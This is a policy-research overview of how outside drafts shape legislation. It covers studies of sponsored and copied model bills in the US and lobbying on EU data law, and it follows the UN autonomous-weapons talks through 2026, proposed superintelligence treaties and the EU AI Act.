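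| Amendment by legislators | 70% of each house | Ordinary majority | Dropped; limit on weakening added in 2020 |

For India, the committee's bill shows which clauses disappeared only after the government took over the text.

| Clause | Indian Privacy Code, 2018 | Srikrishna bill, 2018 | Act, 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting one's data | Right | Right | Right | Kept |
| Seeing one's data | Copy | Summary | Summary | Weakened |
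| Moving data to another company | Right | Right | Nothing | Dropped |
| State surveillance | Judges' written permission | Must be lawful, necessary and proportionate | Government may exempt any agency | Dropped |
| Regulator | National and state commissions, reviewed by Parliament | One authority, chosen with the chief justice's involvement | Board appointed by the government | Weakened |
| Right to Information Act | Takes priority | Refusal only if harm outweighs public interest | All personal information exempt, subject to a general public interest test | Dropped |
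| Refusing biometric identification | No loss of services | Nothing | Nothing | Dropped |
| Highest penalty | 100 million rupees and five years in prison | 150 million rupees or 4% of turnover; prison for some offences | 2.5 billion rupees | Kept, without prison |

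## 2010–2026: What studies of thousands of bills found

People tend to write about a civil society draft when it succeeds or fails dramatically, so individual cases can't show how often outside drafts become law. Several researchers and journalists have counted thousands of these drafts. Most of their headline figures combine drafts from charities, city councils and oil companies, but some of the data can be separated by type of group.

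### Sponsored bills in California

California, where campaign groups have sponsored the main AI safety bills since 2024, has unusually good records of which groups sponsor bills. Committee staff write an analysis of each bill, and it usually names the group sponsor. Kroeger used these analyses to show that sponsored bills pass more often than others. To test whether something other than sponsorship explained the difference, Kroeger matched sponsored bills with unsponsored ones that were similar in features such as length, urgency and the number of legislators backing them. The sponsored bills were still 39 percentage points more likely to become law.

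State agencies and local governments make up a substantial share of the sponsors, and they raise the average advantage. Bills with only government sponsors had an advantage of about 40 points, compared with 21 for bills with at least one sponsor from outside government. This is probably because agencies ask for more uncontroversial technical fixes. The 21-point figure is the relevant one for campaigners, though it covers companies, trade associations and unions as well as charities.

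Even 21 points may overstate how much a sponsor helps a bill pass. Groups choose ideas that look winnable and legislators who can secure votes, and two bills of the same length can differ a lot in popularity. Kroeger could only partly check for this. In the 2011–12 session, sponsored bills were still more likely to pass after accounting for whether any group had declared support or opposition. Sponsors also lobby for their bills, so the advantage reflects their lobbying as well as their drafting.

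Because naming a sponsor is voluntary, groups could keep their names off bills they expected to fail, which would make sponsored bills look more successful than they are. Kroeger tested this by randomly choosing failed bills with no named sponsor and relabelling them as sponsored. Among Assembly bills from 2009 to 2014, relabelling 15% of these failures cut the advantage of sponsored bills from 44 points to 28, and relabelling 50% eliminated it. The habit of naming sponsors also seems to be strong. When the FBI used fake companies to promote two bills in a corruption sting in the late 1980s, the official analyses listed Gulf Shrimp Fisheries, Inc. as a sponsor.

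KQED made a simpler count for 2013–14 by searching 20,214 analyses for variations of the phrase "sponsored by". It found 712 sponsored bills, of which 67% became law, compared with 43% of all bills. The 43% includes the sponsored bills, so the gap between sponsored and unsponsored bills was wider than 24 points. All but four of the 120 legislators carried at least one sponsored bill.

The figure of 712 is probably much too low. Kroeger's records contain about 5,000 bills per session for those years, so 712 would be only 14%. KQED's search may have missed sponsors that staff listed in another form, and everyone KQED interviewed agreed that the public record was incomplete.

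### How software finds copied text

Where no record names a sponsor, researchers have to look for outside authors in the wording. The largest search of this kind was *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom. The two newspapers' method, as the Center for Public Integrity explains it, had five steps:

1. Reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills from groups' websites, news coverage and interviews.
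2. They obtained the text of nearly 1 million bills, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018.
3. To save computing time, the software compared a model with a bill only if the two shared a keyword, such as "guns" or "abortion".
4. It reduced each word to its root, so that "walked" and "walking" both became "walk", and looked for strings of at least six words that appeared in both texts.
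5. It scored each match out of 100, based on the longest shared string, the number of shared strings of five or more words and the number of ten or more. The journalists counted a bill as copied if it scored at least 80.

The *Copy, Paste, Legislate* project found more than 10,000 copied bills, of which over 2,100 became law. It estimated that another 10,000 bills below the cut-off were probably copies too. The method couldn't find copies of models that groups had kept private, so the Center for Public Integrity built a second tool that needed no list of models. According to the project's Online Journalism Awards page, this tool looked for common language in about 60,000 bills and flagged possible models that nobody had identified.

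Matching wording is weak evidence of matching legal effect. Suppose a model bill reads "A developer shall publish its safety plan within thirty days", and a legislator changes "shall" to "may". The last seven words still match, which is enough for the six-word test, but the developer no longer has to publish. If the legislator instead kept the duty but reworded the sentence, the software would find no match.

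Most of the copied bills came from industry and conservative groups, and more than 4,000 benefited industry. Others, including a ban on smoking in workplaces, came from liberal groups. The journalists sorted bills by the main leaning of the group behind the model, so their categories don't separate civil society from business. A conservative think tank is part of civil society, and it may be working with a company. For example, a chain of cancer hospitals asked the Goldwater Institute for help, and the institute then promoted a bill giving dying patients access to experimental drugs. The bill passed in 41 states before Congress adopted a version in 2018.

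The journalists also interviewed more than 50 legislators who had sponsored copied bills. Half knew that the text came from a model bill. Five insisted that they had written it themselves, even though whole passages matched the model.

### Who takes business groups' model bills

The best-known source of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies together with state legislators, most of them Republicans. In the early 2010s, companies paid $7,000 to $25,000 a year to belong, and legislators paid $50. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that he would take ideas home from its meetings, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

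Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, used a leaked scorecard on which ALEC listed 231 of its bills as enacted in 1995. Virginia passed 21 of them, while the median state passed three. He combined the scorecard with a survey of legislators and estimated that a state would pass about 14 ALEC bills if its legislators spent the least time on policy of any in the country, and about two if they spent the most.

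He then looked at 1,236 legislators in ten states. Those with no committee leadership posts took about 17% of their bills from ALEC, and those with three or more took 7%. Committee leaders have more staff and know the subject better, so they need less outside text. The share fell from 35% to 10% among the most conservative legislators, but leadership posts made no detectable difference among the most liberal. This fits the theory of lobbying as a subsidy.

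A charity seeking a sponsor for its draft bill might therefore do best with a sympathetic newcomer, though a newcomer is less able to get the bill through committee. The evidence for charities is indirect, because Hertel-Fernandez found no group on the left that worked in a similar way or on a similar scale. He also had only one year's scorecard, compiled by ALEC itself, but when he checked its entries for the ten states, nearly all matched real laws.

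*Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, by Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, later used software to compare nearly 1,000 leaked business proposals with state bills from 1995 to 2013. The classifier checked for shared concepts as well as shared wording. The table compares their estimate with two other counts of model bills.

| Count | Whose text | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
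|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC's own figures, 2009 | Business | 826 | 115 | 14% |
| Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, 1995–2013 | Business | 10,370 | 1,573 | 15% |
| USA Today and Arizona Republic, 2010–2018 | All types | At least 10,000 | Over 2,100 | About 21% |

These shares are far below the 67% that KQED found for sponsored bills in California. They come from different states and years, and there are no comparable figures for ordinary bills, so they can't show whether copying a model helped. But a Californian sponsor usually works on its bill until the final vote, whereas a legislator can introduce a model bill in an afternoon. Hertel-Fernandez suspected that some legislators did so only to signal support for business, knowing the bill would fail.

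### LobbyPlag and the European data protection law

In early 2013, members of the European Parliament were amending the bill that became the European Union's data protection law. A German website called LobbyPlag put lobbyists' papers next to the amendments to show which passages were identical. The Daily Dot reported 64 matches, including text from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce. Hastings (2013) reported in *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'* that between 22% and 25% of the amendments by three British members contained suggestions from companies. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, found that five members had submitted identical amendments containing a passage that Amazon and eBay favoured.

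EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found some of the copied text, including a definition of pseudonymous data (data in which codes replace people's names), in the first committee opinion that the Parliament adopted. That committee only advised the one in charge of the bill, so the wording could still be removed at several later points.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013) reported that "dozens" of amendments were copied from corporate papers. None of these counts separates out amendments copied from digital rights groups, which were lobbying for the opposite changes, so the figures can't show which side supplied more of the text. Pasting in a charity's wording would be the same practice as pasting in Amazon's, but several of the organisations publicising the results were digital rights groups and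 had little reason to look for copying from their own side.

Pseudonymous data came up again in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) is based on a side-by-side reading of the proposal and industry papers. DigitalEurope, a trade association, had asked the Commission to stop treating pseudonymous data as personal when the recipient couldn't reasonably identify anyone. The proposal does roughly this in different words, so a search for six-word strings might well miss it.

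Other matches in the same analysis are looser. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests for personal data that would take "disproportionate effort" to answer. The Commission instead proposed letting them refuse people who abuse the right to ask, a test that depends on the person's motives rather than the company's effort. The German government had also lobbied for the change. The two campaign groups concluded that insurers had probably influenced the proposal on automated decisions more than technology companies had.

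### Matching by meaning, and early work on AI policy

Language models can now do some of this comparison by meaning. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) describes a method that gives a model the old and new versions of an article and prompts it to write a sentence that a lobby wanting the change might put in a position paper. The method then searches summaries of real lobby papers for similar sentences. It covers 88,853 amendments. But a match shows only that a lobby wanted something similar, and many voters and the legislator may have wanted it too.

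Research on borrowed text in AI policy has started with official guidance, which is easier to pass than laws. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) compares guidance on using AI in schools by counting shared strings of five, eight and ten words and by scoring how close sentences are in meaning. In one example, guidance from West Virginia and Utah shares wording with a template by TeachAI, an education initiative. The counts don't show who copied whom. Guidance also tends to impose little on technology companies, so it is poor evidence of what would happen to a safety bill they opposed.

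*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments to American federal agencies on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information, and separated civil society from business. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as companies did, and more than three times as many research articles. Companies therefore don't seem to be overwhelming regulators with evidence, at least in public comments.

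Supplying evidence does not always change a rule, however. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Letters from small and varied groups

Few campaign groups can afford to lobby all year, but any organisation in California can write to the committee considering a bill. In *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024) studied letters on 1,914 Assembly bills from 2001 to 2020. The bills covered areas affected by climate change, such as water, energy and farming, and about 40% of them died in committee.

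The researchers sorted the letter writers into types, such as environmental charities or farm trade associations, and measured how varied each bill's supporters were. They squared each type's share of the letters, added the squares and divided one by the total. If a bill has ten letters, six from one type and one each from four others, its score is 1 ÷ (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²), or 2.5. The score is lower than five, the number of types that wrote, because one type sent most of the letters.

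The full index also counts letters from groups that weren't major lobbyists. If N is the variety score and S is the number of those letters, the index is ln(N + 1) × √(S + 1). A bill to exempt small poultry farms from inspections had a variety score of 3.2 and 23 such letters, which gives an index of about 7. About one bill in twenty scored higher.

With lobbying and other factors held constant, a bill with no letters of support had a 52% chance of leaving committee, compared with 84% for a bill with an index of 7. The gap was wider when no major lobbyist wrote in support, at 42% versus 86%. When ten or more major lobbyists wrote in support, the index made no detectable difference. Letters from small groups therefore seem to matter most when a bill has no powerful supporters.

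More lobbying, by contrast, was associated with a lower chance of leaving committee. Bills that lobbyists ignored left committee more than 80% of the time, while those with 50 or more recorded instances of lobbying almost never did. The records don't show which side each lobbyist was on, but earlier research suggests that lobbying most benefits a bill's opponents.

The letters may partly reflect a bill's existing popularity or its sponsor's skill at organising. Many also came from small businesses such as vineyards, so the result isn't specific to charities. Still, asking a varied set of allies for letters takes little money or effort, and is one of the few tactics here that a small group could easily copy.

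### Which groups get their way

CalMatters, a Californian news site, compared how often bills advanced or died as individual organisations wanted. It included every organisation that had declared a position on at least 25 bills since January 2023.

| Organisation | Type | Bills that went its way |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County District Attorney | Local government | 89% |
| California Labor Federation | Unions | 67% |
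| League of California Cities | Local governments | 55% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Business | 44% |
| Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association | Anti-tax campaign | 29% |

Civil society groups appear near both ends of the full ranking. The civil liberties group ACLU California Action was among the 25 most successful organisations, and the anti-tax campaign came last. Democrats have held large majorities in both houses since 2018, so agreeing with them probably mattered more than being a charity or a business. The successful groups might do much worse in a Republican state.

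The 44% figure understates the Chamber of Commerce's success. Each year it names the bills it most wants to stop, and 15 of the 19 on its 2023 list died. The League of California Cities told CalMatters that success rates also leave out the bills it modifies before they pass and those it discourages before anyone introduces them.

Counts of enacted bills have a similar gap, because they don't show what legislators removed before passage. California's 2018 privacy law and the Illinois biometric law would both count as successes for outside drafting, regardless of any such cuts.

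## 2013–2026: Draft treaties on autonomous weapons and superintelligent AI

Treaty talks can show which clauses were removed better than counts of enacted bills can, because the chair circulates a series of dated drafts. In the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the drafts and transcripts show when clauses that campaigners wanted were removed, and in one case why. No such record exists for draft treaties to stop companies from building superintelligent AI, because governments haven't opened talks on any of them.

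An autonomous weapon selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Someone activates the weapon, and its sensors and software then determine what it hits and when. Some of these weapons are decades old, such as the Phalanx gun, which American warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Campaigners worry more about newer drones that use AI to find vehicles or people across a wide area, because the user may not know who will be hit.

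### From landmines to killer robots

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a ban on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London the following April. Several of its founders, including Jody Williams, had worked on the landmine ban, as had Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who became its coordinator. They again built a broad coalition around one simple demand, with the support of a few friendly governments. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, has more than 300 member organisations, according to B.T.'s *FN-aftale om dræberrobotter skuffer organisationer* (2026).

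Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose consensus rule had already prevented it from banning mines. In November 2019 the campaign circulated a list of elements that a treaty should contain and left the exact wording to governments. *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Docherty, 2020), a companion paper that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch prepared with her students at the Harvard clinic, explains the list. Hundreds of organisations can probably agree on an outline more easily than on a full text. But friendly governments couldn't formally propose the list as it stood, and the campaign's influence is harder to trace because the list has little distinctive wording to look for in later drafts.

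### What the campaign proposed

The first element is a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The second is a ban on developing, producing or using weapons that by their nature operate without such control, and weapons that select people as targets, even under human control. The third is a set of steps states must take to keep control over every other weapon that selects and attacks targets.

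The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British group in the campaign. Article 36 (2016) listed predictable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement and accountability among the key elements of such control. Docherty sorts the requirements for control into three groups. Suppose an officer sends an autonomous drone to destroy radar sets. First, the officer needs to know what else is in the area and what the drone might mistake for a radar set, and needs time to consider this. Second, the drone has to behave predictably and let the officer call off the attack. Third, the mission needs limits on its area, duration and kinds of target, so that what the officer knew at launch is still true when the drone strikes.

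Critics say the phrase is too vague for a treaty. Docherty replies that international law already relies on similar standards, such as a commander's "effective control" over troops, and that courts and governments clarify them over time. That is a fair answer for lawyers judging an attack afterwards, but it helps engineers less, because they have to know how much control is enough when they design the weapon. The positive obligations would have to specify that.

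The proposed treaty covers every weapon that uses sensors to pick targets, but restricts far fewer of them. Docherty thinks it would be unlikely to affect Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome, which fire at missiles within tight limits and which a person can override. The treaty would apply to police as well as armies. Docherty responds to the worry that a ban might hold back civilian research by saying it would apply only to technology useful solely for the banned weapons or explicitly intended for them.

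### The Red Cross position

The ICRC also wants a binding treaty, but says it isn't seeking to ban all autonomous weapons. It favours prohibiting weapons whose effects users can't predict and weapons that target people, and restricting the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. These prohibitions are close to the campaign's, which appeared about eighteen months before the ICRC's recommendations of May 2021. But the two organisations had been in the same meetings for years, so the order of publication doesn't show who influenced whom. The campaign's general duty goes further, because it would cover future weapons that no specific clause anticipates.

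The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues for banning autonomous weapons that target people, starting with the danger to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The law protects these soldiers, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't put them at serious risk. It also expects police forces and armed groups to acquire the weapons. For other targets, it would allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would rule out attacks on a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while it carries troops but may be carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes.

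### The official text and what it lost

In 2023 the convention's members told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented a "rolling text" in 2024, which became the base text, and revised it from session to session.

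The December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS, 2025) covers much of the campaign's subject matter in weaker terms. It describes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as "needed" to comply with the law. States "should" limit a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks, make sure they can switch it off in time, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission. The firmest clauses mostly repeat existing law, such as the ban on attacking civilians. One forbids using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, which covers part of what the campaign wanted to ban. The text does not prohibit weapons that target people.

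The chair's draft report of July 2026 also left out a limit on targets that earlier versions had included. The December text had restricted the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC understood as things that are military by nature. In August the ICRC supplied full wording for two new clauses, one restoring this limit and the other banning weapons that target people.

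On 3 September, the day before the talks were due to finish, In den Bosch cut another paragraph, under which states were not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that they couldn't use lawfully. According to a machine transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. Since "should" might have weakened duties that states already had, he removed the whole paragraph and suggested that later negotiations could return to it. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss but didn't block the text. He mentioned neither of the ICRC's clauses when he summarised the day's changes.

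Campaigners spent the final months defending the chair's text instead of promoting their own. Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged governments to strengthen the text and support it as a basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked them to keep the clauses on switching weapons off and on human approval of changes to a mission. It also wanted "human" to modify both "judgment" and "control", perhaps because a government could otherwise argue that control by software was enough.

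The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still considered the remaining text a solid basis for a treaty, according to another machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached a similar verdict. Supporters of a treaty had accepted a weaker text, hoping to get negotiations in return.

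### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This is the campaign's own count, and it combines states that wanted a treaty with states that were only willing to negotiate one.

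The decisive bargaining took place in private. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the proposed mandate changed. Magnus Løvold openly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but his account of the outcome agrees with Jurist's.

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
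| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

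The conference closed at 4:45 on Saturday morning. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 writing an instrument and will decide only at the end whether to recommend a binding one. Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, called this a "significant step forward". He told AFP that the process would settle which weapons states could ban and which they would regulate, although the mandate no longer contained the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states hadn't agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

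Russia and the United States opposed a binding mandate for different reasons. Russia had argued in September that existing law already covered autonomous weapons, that they could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States preferred voluntary standards. Løvold reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" on the last night, apparently because its delegation had no instructions to accept it.

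### How one state can block a treaty

Under the convention's consensus rule, one member can stop 127 others from starting negotiations. The rule also affects the wording long before anyone formally objects, because the majority can't outvote a reluctant state and has little to offer it except concessions. In Geneva, the majority made several concessions in one night, and each became the starting point for the next.

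Any government that supported a treaty could also have vetoed the final text and let the expert group's mandate lapse, which would have closed a group Russia wanted to keep as a place for discussion. The supporters evidently preferred two more years of talks to none. But the new mandate also requires consensus, so the same few governments can block a binding text in 2028.

The General Assembly decides by vote. In 2023, 164 states backed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which Austria tabled with 43 co-sponsors, according to the ICRC (2024). A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to three and led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. The United States supported both resolutions, then joined Russia in voting against a third in November 2025. None of the three opened treaty negotiations, though the Assembly can do so, as it did for the treaty banning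 nuclear weapons.

After the Geneva conference, the Future of Life Institute, an American charity that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), which called for taking the issue to another forum. Løvold drew the same conclusion. So far, no government is known to have convened a separate conference like the one that produced the landmine ban. Russia says discussing the weapons in another forum would be counterproductive. Britain considers the convention uniquely suited to the subject because its talks draw on legal, military and technical expertise.

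A separate treaty could be much stronger, but it would probably start without Russia and the United States. It might still help if its members refused to sell components for banned weapons, and armies outside the treaty might come to avoid those weapons, as some did with landmines. The benefit would be smaller than it was for mines because the countries most likely to use advanced autonomous weapons would be among those outside the treaty.

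The ICRC cites this convention's early ban on blinding lasers as a precedent, but its own paper describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality" and spreading fast, which weakens the comparison. The lasers were still prototypes when they were banned, whereas several armies now have autonomous weapons and would have to restrict or retire them.

### Full drafts on superintelligent AI

Superintelligent AI would far surpass people at nearly all mental work. Some researchers believe that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that governments should stop companies from building one until somebody does. Several of them have drafted complete treaties, which Stop Killer Robots chose not to do for autonomous weapons. In November 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft built around a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of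 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, put another online in September 2025 to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

That November, four other researchers at MIRI, led by Aaron Scher, published the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would have to report runs above 10²² in advance so that inspectors could monitor them. By outside estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, twenty times the cap. People could keep using existing AI systems that were safe, but companies couldn't train more powerful ones.

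To enforce the cap, governments would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common chip for training AI, would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that, so 16 of them would perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second. Someone with a hidden cluster of that size could break the cap, but a run of 10²⁴ calculations would take about five years.

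If someone could link a hundred hidden clusters over the internet, the same run would take about 18 days. And if researchers found ways to cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, then after three years a permitted run would match one that had originally needed 27 times as much. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors could visit suspected sites, and members would share intelligence and protect whistleblowers.

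Members of the agreement could take "protective actions" against any country, even a non-member, that appeared to be building superintelligence. These actions begin with measures such as trade restrictions and extend to sabotaging or destroying the country's data centres.

### Objections to the AI drafts

One objection is that neither Washington nor Beijing would sign, and Scher and his co-authors concede that the political will doesn't exist. They offer the text as a direction for research and policy. A finished draft could be useful if a serious accident suddenly changed governments' minds, since diplomats would have little time to work out chip thresholds. But the model nuclear weapons convention was also ready years in advance, and its central clauses went unused because the states that had to carry them out refused.

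Critics also doubt that inspectors could catch a government that cheated. The drafters propose several overlapping checks, so that a government would have to evade all of them to cheat. Their case is reasonable for new chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and for large data centres, because they use enormous amounts of electricity. The checks would be weaker for chips already sold before the agreement began, and weaker still for research, which a few people can do on a whiteboard.

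The ban on research would also limit researchers' freedom. Governments have long kept some nuclear research secret, but AI research takes place openly in thousands of universities and companies, and the same paper can make a medical system cheaper to train and superintelligence easier to build. The drafters accept this restriction because they think a cap on computing power alone would fail as methods improved. They say their proposal was adequate for the AI of 2025 but warn that later advances could make it less effective, so its thresholds become less reliable the longer governments wait.

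Destroying another country's data centre could start a war, possibly between nuclear powers. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, which would be worse, and that governments are less likely to miscalculate if they know in advance what would provoke an attack. How convincing this is depends almost entirely on how likely the reader thinks extinction is. A government that put the risk at 1% would have little reason to accept the clause, and might reject the whole agreement because of it.

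No government is known to have tabled any of these drafts, which have so far only been published and discussed among researchers. By contrast, governments have negotiated over some of Stop Killer Robots' main ideas, though never from the campaign's own paper. The landmine campaign was also able to get a treaty without the reluctant powers, but campaigners for a treaty on superintelligence can't do the same because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

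### Clause by clause

No autonomous weapons treaty exists yet, so the outcomes below are provisional. This section compares the campaign's elements with the official draft of December 2025 and notes later changes. The drafts on superintelligent AI have no official text to compare with.

| Clause | Campaign's elements, 2019–2020 | Official draft, December 2025 | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
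| Legal form | Binding treaty | Left open | Undecided until at least 2028 |
| General duty | Maintain meaningful human control | Human judgement and control "needed" | Weakened |
| Weapons beyond human control | No development, production or use | No use if effects can't be anticipated and limited | Weakened |
| Weapons that target people | Banned | Nothing | Dropped |
| Making unlawful weapons | Banned | States "shall refrain" | Dropped in September 2026 |
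| Keeping control of other weapons | Binding obligations | Measures that states "should" take | Weakened |
| Police use | Covered | Rules for armed conflict only | Dropped |

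## 2021–2026: AI laws in the European Union, Brazil and the United Kingdom

Several governments have drafted laws on the AI that employers, police forces and border agencies already use, though none has opened talks on a treaty about superintelligent AI. The European Union published its draft in April 2021, and campaigners there wrote amendments to it. In Brazil, campaigners pressed the Senate to replace a bill that industry liked. Britain had no government AI bill to amend, and its trade unions published a complete bill of their own in 2024.

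### Amending the Commission's text

Only the European Commission can propose EU legislation. A petition with a million signatures can ask for a law, but the Commission may refuse. A petition against biometric mass surveillance collected fewer than 100,000, so the Commission's proposal was the only possible base text. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopt amendments and then settle their differences in private talks called trilogues. Negotiators work from a table with the three institutions' texts side by side. A demand missing from all three has very little chance, so outside groups have to win over the Parliament or enough governments before the talks begin.

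The proposal sorted AI by risk. It banned a few uses, set detailed duties for listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and required that people be told when they were dealing with some other AI systems. Most duties fell on providers, which develop a system, and few on deployers, which use it. *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with software that scores welfare claimants. A company that sells the software to several cities is the provider and the cities are deployers, but a city that builds its own has both sets of duties.

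In November 2021 ten organisations, including EDRi and the international digital rights group Access Now, drafted a joint statement on behalf of 114 groups. *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (Amnesty International, 2021) sets out nine goals and mostly specifies which articles to change and how. For example, the Commission's draft banned social scoring only by public authorities. The groups wanted the ban to cover companies too, and to drop the word "trustworthiness" and the phrase "over a certain period of time". The final ban covers companies and omits "trustworthiness", but keeps the other phrase.

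The groups had less success with the law's structure. Under the proposal, the Commission could add new uses to the high-risk list, but only within eight fixed areas, and it couldn't add bans at all. The statement asked for one procedure for updating everything. The Act only requires the Commission to review the bans every year, and the areas by August 2028 and every four years after that, so adding a ban or an area still takes a new law.

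### Biometric surveillance and emotion recognition

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually by matching their faces against a database. The Commission's draft barred police from doing this live in public places, with exceptions for missing children, terrorist threats and people suspected of serious crimes. The groups wanted a ban without exceptions that also covered companies and recorded video.

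The Parliament gave them most of this in June 2023. It banned all live identification in public and let police search recordings only after a serious crime and with a judge's permission. The centre-right group, the largest in the Parliament, tried to restore the exceptions for live use but lost the vote.

National governments had kept the exceptions in their version of the text, and negotiators restored them in the trilogue of December 2023. Police may now use live identification to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry at least four years in prison. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police may start first and apply within 24 hours. They may also search recordings for a suspect, with similar approval. A country must pass its own law before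 its police can use the live exceptions, which gives campaigners another chance to stop them. Iwańska and colleagues advise supporting governments that want stricter limits than the Act's.

The ban on emotion recognition, software that claims to infer feelings from a face, a voice or a pulse, shows more clearly which clauses governments resisted. The groups asked for a general ban, and the Parliament voted to ban the software in policing, border control, workplaces and education. The Act bans it in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, but not in policing or border control, where security agencies would use it.

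The groups also wanted to stop police from using AI to predict offences, but the Act bans such predictions only when they are about an individual and rest solely on profiling or personality traits. A system that also uses other evidence may be legal, and so may one that predicts where crimes will happen.

It is hard to say how much of this the statement caused. The EU's data protection authorities had called for bans on face recognition in public and on most emotion recognition in June 2021, five months before the groups did, and members of the Parliament would have had reason to listen to both. It is safer to say that the campaign kept these demands in front of the Parliament for two years, with wording ready to use.

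### Impact assessments, the register and complaints

The Commission's proposal didn't require users of high-risk AI to assess how a system might affect people's rights. The statement called for all users to do this before they start using a system, and the Parliament supported this requirement, with few exceptions. The Act limits the duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that screens job applicants with AI has to do an assessment, but a supermarket using the same software doesn't.

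The proposal also included a public database that would list the high-risk systems providers sold, but not who used them. The groups wanted it to list every deployment and the results of the impact assessment. Under the Act, public authorities have to register their use of most high-risk systems, but private companies don't. Police, border and asylum authorities register in a section that the public can't see, so a lawyer for an asylum seeker can't use the database to find out whether software assessed her client.

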